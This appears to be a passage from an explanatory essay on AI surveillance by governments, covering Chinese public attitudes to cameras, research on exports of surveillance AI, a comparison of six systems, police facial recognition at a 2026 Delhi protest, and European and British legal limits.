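Fear of answering honestly could easily inflate the overall level of support for cameras. It is a poor explanation for the lower support for phone monitoring, since anyone willing to tell a survey that they oppose state monitoring of their chats could presumably have said the same about cameras. The effects of reading about repression are also fairly reliable, because people were randomly assigned what to read and every group had some reason to be cautious. If the reading itself frightened people into giving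 safer answers, the true fall in support would be larger than the surveys found.

### What approval of a camera covers

Surveys only partly confirm the public support that Chinese officials cite to justify the whole surveillance system. Chen and Zhan found that people who worried about their personal safety were more likely than others to support street cameras but less likely to support the analysis of phone use, so they evidently did not see the two as parts of one service. The same was true of people who worried about social stability, which officials say surveillance protects.

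People may tolerate political monitoring as long as it seems to happen to someone else. Reading about the homeowners lowered respondents' support for street cameras only slightly. A respondent who has never petitioned the government might disapprove of what happened to the homeowners and still think the cameras are worth having.

In practice, residents can't approve of cameras for preventing crime but refuse their use against critics, because the same cameras serve both purposes and residents have no say in who is on the watchlist. Public support for crime prevention therefore helps a government build a system it can also use against critics, whether or not the public would support that use.

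### Whether surveillance can keep a government in power

Chen and Zhan found that compliance faded even when the authorities reinforced the surveillance. If keeping power forever depends on people becoming permanently obedient, this result is evidence against some people's fear that a government with enough surveillance could never lose power.

Another weakness is that people hide their political views out of fear, which Carter and colleagues call "preference falsification." The economist Timur Kuran coined the term to explain the rapid decline of the Soviet Union. People who keep quiet don't know how many others agree with them, and neither does the government. If a few speak up and survive, many others may follow, so a regime can look secure until shortly before it falls.

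Cameras could prevent this if the police use them to find those first few people. That doesn't require the public to obey out of habit or approve of the system, and it might work even after most people have stopped noticing the cameras. Surveillance could therefore still protect a government after its effect on compliance fades.

Cameras may also help a government last longer without frightening people, by making streets safer and the government more popular. Ma and colleagues found that denser camera networks were associated with greater satisfaction with the government, a greater sense of security and longer working hours. People in heavily watched cities might overstate their satisfaction out of caution, but they would have less reason to exaggerate their working hours.

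A government can't easily get the full benefit of both fear and popularity. People have to know about political monitoring for it to frighten them, but support for the cameras falls when they learn about it. Chen and Zhan expect governments to respond by making surveillance and repression more secretive. That might keep the cameras popular, but the police would then have to find and stop opponents who did not know they had anything to fear.

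## Whether the technology makes governments more repressive

Autocracies and weak democracies buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their political institutions tend to deteriorate at the same time. This doesn't show that the cameras caused the deterioration, because a president frightened by protests may close newspapers, arrest opponents and buy cameras in the same year, and would probably have done the first two without the cameras. The evidence of an effect is better inside countries that were already repressive. The pilot counties Xu studied in China detained more political prisoners once they had street cameras, and facial recognition made it much easier for Moscow's police to pick known activists out of a metro crowd.

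### Who uses it

In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein published *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, an index of 176 countries, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies.

These figures show that dictators aren't the only ones who want the technology, but they provide little evidence about repression. Advanced democracies are richer, and a free press makes government purchases easier to discover. The percentages also reflect only whether a country used AI surveillance, so a country with a single smart-city project counted the same as China.

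Feldstein called the index a snapshot because he had one full-time researcher and some volunteers to compile it. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues checked the 1,300 sources in the index's bibliography and could confirm an international AI deal in only 313. Some of the other sources may still be good evidence that a government uses the technology, for example where the supplier was local. Feldstein extended the index to 179 countries in 2022, and there seems to have been no update since.

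### From police contracts to exports

Police demand has also helped build the Chinese industry that now exports facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won police contracts after local unrest, and they treated those contracts as politically motivated. The companies wrote about 49 percent more software within two years and were three times as likely to begin exporting. One likely reason is that developers need enormous numbers of faces to train their software, and the police can supply more of them than almost any private customer. But companies that were already about to grow may also have been better at winning contracts, so the contracts may not explain all of the growth.

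The economists' study of exports covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. For smart-city systems, China had 158 deals and Germany 124.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
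| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, even though mature democracies made more than twice as many deals as the other countries. They compare these imports with trade in other advanced technology, such as robots and genetic equipment, so a poor autocracy that imports several camera systems but hardly any robots counts as an unusually heavy importer of surveillance AI. China's surveillance exports go disproportionately to such governments, unlike its exports of other advanced technology or American exports of surveillance AI.

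Counting deals is a crude way to measure trade in surveillance, because a contract to equip one bridge counts as much as Huawei's "Safe City" project in Laos. The data also include an Israeli company's work helping Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets, which does not appear to involve cameras. Companies seem less likely to hide embarrassing deals than one might expect, since American and Chinese companies have openly announced deals with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

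### What happens to the countries that buy

Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. Their purchases did not rise beforehand, so these governments were probably reacting to the unrest, much as Chinese police do. The same governments did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that some governments want the equipment for political control.

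The second half of the argument, that the technology makes governments more repressive, is weaker. Beraja and colleagues found that these purchases coincided with a broader decline in the quality of political institutions, but they found no similar decline in elections when mature democracies imported the technology. They suggest that trade in AI may be creating more autocracies. But unrest could cause both the purchase and the decline, and a government that has already decided to crush its opponents has an obvious reason to buy the technology.

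A better test would compare governments that faced similar unrest and wanted the same equipment, where some failed to get it because a loan fell through or a supplier pulled out. If institutions declined just as fast without the cameras, the cameras were probably a symptom of the decline. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, which would also need to establish which of the systems worked.

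### Western suppliers and sanctions

Even among autocracies and weak democracies, about three-quarters of the deals in the table were with suppliers outside China, many of them American or European. A ban on Chinese cameras alone would therefore leave most of this trade in place, at least by number of deals.

Western companies also make parts for systems that others build. The Reuters investigation of the Moscow metro found that companies behind the city's facial recognition had used chips from the American firms Nvidia and Intel. Both firms stopped selling to Russia after it invaded Ukraine, but Reuters found customs records showing that their products still arrived through third parties.

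Citing abuses in Xinjiang, the United States has restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and iFlyTek, since October 2019. Both have continued to sell AI to Chinese police or courts. The restrictions may have raised the companies' costs or lost them customers abroad, but no study appears to have measured this.

Sanctions could make surveillance harder to monitor, too, by giving police a reason to avoid open tenders, as in Hong Kong.

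### Six systems side by side

Sania and colleagues studied how individual systems work instead of which governments buy them. They examined two from autocracies, the Xinjiang platform and Sfera, and four from democracies: Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, Britain's facial recognition vans, the Lavender system the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza, and the SlimmeCheck system Amsterdam developed to detect welfare fraud.

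The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchasing and testing to its current state, using public documents, audits, leaks and news reports. At each stage they looked for features that could help a government coerce people, avoid accountability or exclude a minority, among other things.

They had expected these features to vary strongly with the type of government, but found that they did not. Officials in both democracies and autocracies had connected databases widely, and the rules often failed to deter misuse. Human checks failed in democracies as well. Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds confirming that a target Lavender had picked was male, although the army said analysts checked each target against international law. In Amsterdam, developers found during testing that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were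 not Dutch.

The choice of cases limits what this comparison can prove. Sania and colleagues needed systems with plenty of public documentation in English, which probably favours those that had already caused a scandal. They also compared the systems without regard to scale or impact, so a welfare pilot in one city counts as much as the platform that helped fill Xinjiang's camps.

More importantly, they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later work. A study designed this way can find dangerous features in a democracy but can't establish how often a court, an auditor or a newspaper stops them from doing harm. SlimmeCheck, one of the study's six cases, suggests that this does happen, since officials dismantled it after a series of bias audits. But it is the only one of the six known to have been formally dismantled, and the American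 and British systems are still expanding, so a single closure is not much reassurance.

### Facial recognition at a protest in Delhi

India is harder to classify because the democracy indexes disagree about what kind of government it has. On 20 June 2026, students began a protest at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, over leaked papers from a national medical entrance exam. They belonged to the Cockroach Janta Party, a movement that Human Rights Watch (2026) traces to the chief justice's remark comparing unemployed young people to cockroaches. Police used tear gas and batons against a march to parliament on 20 July, and the authorities suspended mobile internet. Five days later, the education minister resigned and the protesters went home.

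Delhi's police network has about 25,000 cameras, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. Only 2,100 new AI-enabled cameras were working when the government opened the network's latest phase in February. A petition described by The News Minute alleges that police at the protest used AI-enabled smart glasses and a van with facial recognition, and checked people's fingerprints against a national database without arresting them.

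The police confirmed part of this in the Supreme Court. They said their software had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July, including 92 linked to more than ten cases each (Roy, *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, 18 August). According to the police, the system holds data only on people accused of serious offences and does not create profiles of everyone present.

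The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, added that officers check a match in the field before acting on it. He had already told the Delhi High Court that filming the protest served a "legitimate state interest" and that the protesters' own leaders had told them to film everything, according to ThePrint's *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC* (2026). His argument has some merit. Police who expect violence at a large march have good reason to look for people with a violent history, and marchers in a public square can hardly expect nobody to film them.

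But the software had to measure everyone's face to find those 2,873 people, so much depends on whether the police kept the data on the others. Someone accused of a crime may also be innocent, and may have been accused because of an earlier protest. In 2019 the Indian Express found that Delhi police had compiled a collection of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" from protest footage and were using facial recognition on it. If the police still have such a list, going to one protest could get a person flagged at the next.

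It isn't clear how many faces the police were looking for. The News Minute found published figures of about 20,000, 300,000 and 350,000 for the main database. A larger database produces more false matches. At one false match per 100 million comparisons, roughly the rate in the British laboratory test at a threshold of 55, scanning 100,000 faces would produce about 20 false matches with the smallest list and 350 with the largest. The petition says that Delhi police count a similarity score of 80 percent as a match, but the error rate at that score can't be known without testing their software.

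### No ruling yet

Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, challenged the surveillance in the Delhi High Court while the protest was still going on. She alleged that police had filmed people eating, resting and getting medical help, and she wanted the recordings destroyed. On 27 July the government argued that the case was now pointless because the protest had ended. The judges suggested that she "let things cool down further" and bring a more general petition later. Many protests last a few days and most court cases take months, so courts will rarely rule on how police watch protests if they set these cases aside once the protest ends.

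The Supreme Court acted faster on police violence. On 28 July it ordered police to preserve their camera and drone footage and barred them from publishing protesters' personal data, according to *India dispatch* (Chaturvedi, 2026). The order protects evidence of beatings, but it also requires police to keep recordings that Ghosh wanted them to delete.

The court then set up a committee under a retired judge, R. Subhash Reddy. Its task includes deciding whether the surveillance respected protesters' rights to privacy and assembly (The Leaflet, *Supreme Court Constitutes High-Powered Committee to Probe Police Action*). The chief justice wanted the committee's opinion on facial recognition before the court considered it. The committee opened its complaints website on 14 October (Hindustan Times, *Jantar Mantar July protests*, 2026). By 2 December, only two protesters had complained (Jain, *Gen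 Z Protest Violence*, 2026).

Two complaints from a protest of thousands could mean that few people have a grievance, that they don't trust the committee, or that they are afraid. A simpler explanation for facial recognition is that people may never have known a passing officer's glasses scanned them.

India has no specific law on facial recognition. Delhi's police rely on an order they issued themselves in June 2022. In a 2017 judgment, the Supreme Court required any limit on privacy to have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim and use the least restrictive means, so the petitioners have a serious argument if a court rules on it. Chaturvedi complains that the court is making up its framework one hearing at a time, and that nothing binds the next state government that faces a protest.

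### Which kind of country this is evidence about

Unlike V-Dem, the export study would class India as a mature democracy, because it uses the Polity index, which gave the country 9 on a scale from −10 to 10. India has 1.4 billion people, so reclassifying it changes any count of how many people live under authoritarian surveillance, even if the surveillance itself stays the same.

The timing doesn't suggest that AI cameras turned India into an autocracy, if it is one. V-Dem first gave it that label in its 2021 report, largely because of pressure on the press, critics and civil society. Delhi police were already using facial recognition by then, but on a much smaller scale than today. The cameras also didn't keep the minister in office, though they may still help the police pursue the people who forced him out. After the march, police said they were using footage from AI-enabled cameras to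 identify people involved in violence. *India's 'Cockroach' protesters face ongoing legal pressure* (Krishnan, 2026) reported activists' claims that a crackdown was continuing despite promises to drop the cases.

### What democracies forbid

The European Union has gone furthest in writing limits into law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding abducted people, preventing imminent terrorist attacks and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use. In Sweden, for example, a prosecutor must give permission in advance.

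The Act is less strict about searches of recorded footage, which it classes as high-risk but does not ban. Police usually need recordings to trace people after a protest, so the Act's strictest rule covers the method that is less useful for this. The Act also exempts national security.

An early test of the rules came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine participants. Campaigners argued that this violated the Act. A huge crowd still marched through Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not fine participants. The size of the crowd may have influenced that decision more than the Act did, since fining so many people would have been a great deal of work.

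British court rulings have changed how police use live facial recognition without stopping its use. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Forces then wrote more detailed policies and kept using the technology. On 21 April 2026 the High Court upheld the London force's policy against a challenge by Shaun Thompson, whom the software had mistaken for his brother, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

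Judges and reporters have been better at forcing governments to disclose what they do. Delhi's police told the Supreme Court how many people they had identified at a political protest, whereas Glukhin could not get Moscow's police to admit to a single search. In Britain, published tests led Essex Police to suspend its cameras and the Home Office to replace biased software. None of this would help a protester whom the software had correctly identified in a country where protest is a crime. Such scrutiny works only while courts can demand answers and newspapers can print them. In India, V-Dem had recorded pressure on the press years before Delhi's police began wearing smart glasses.
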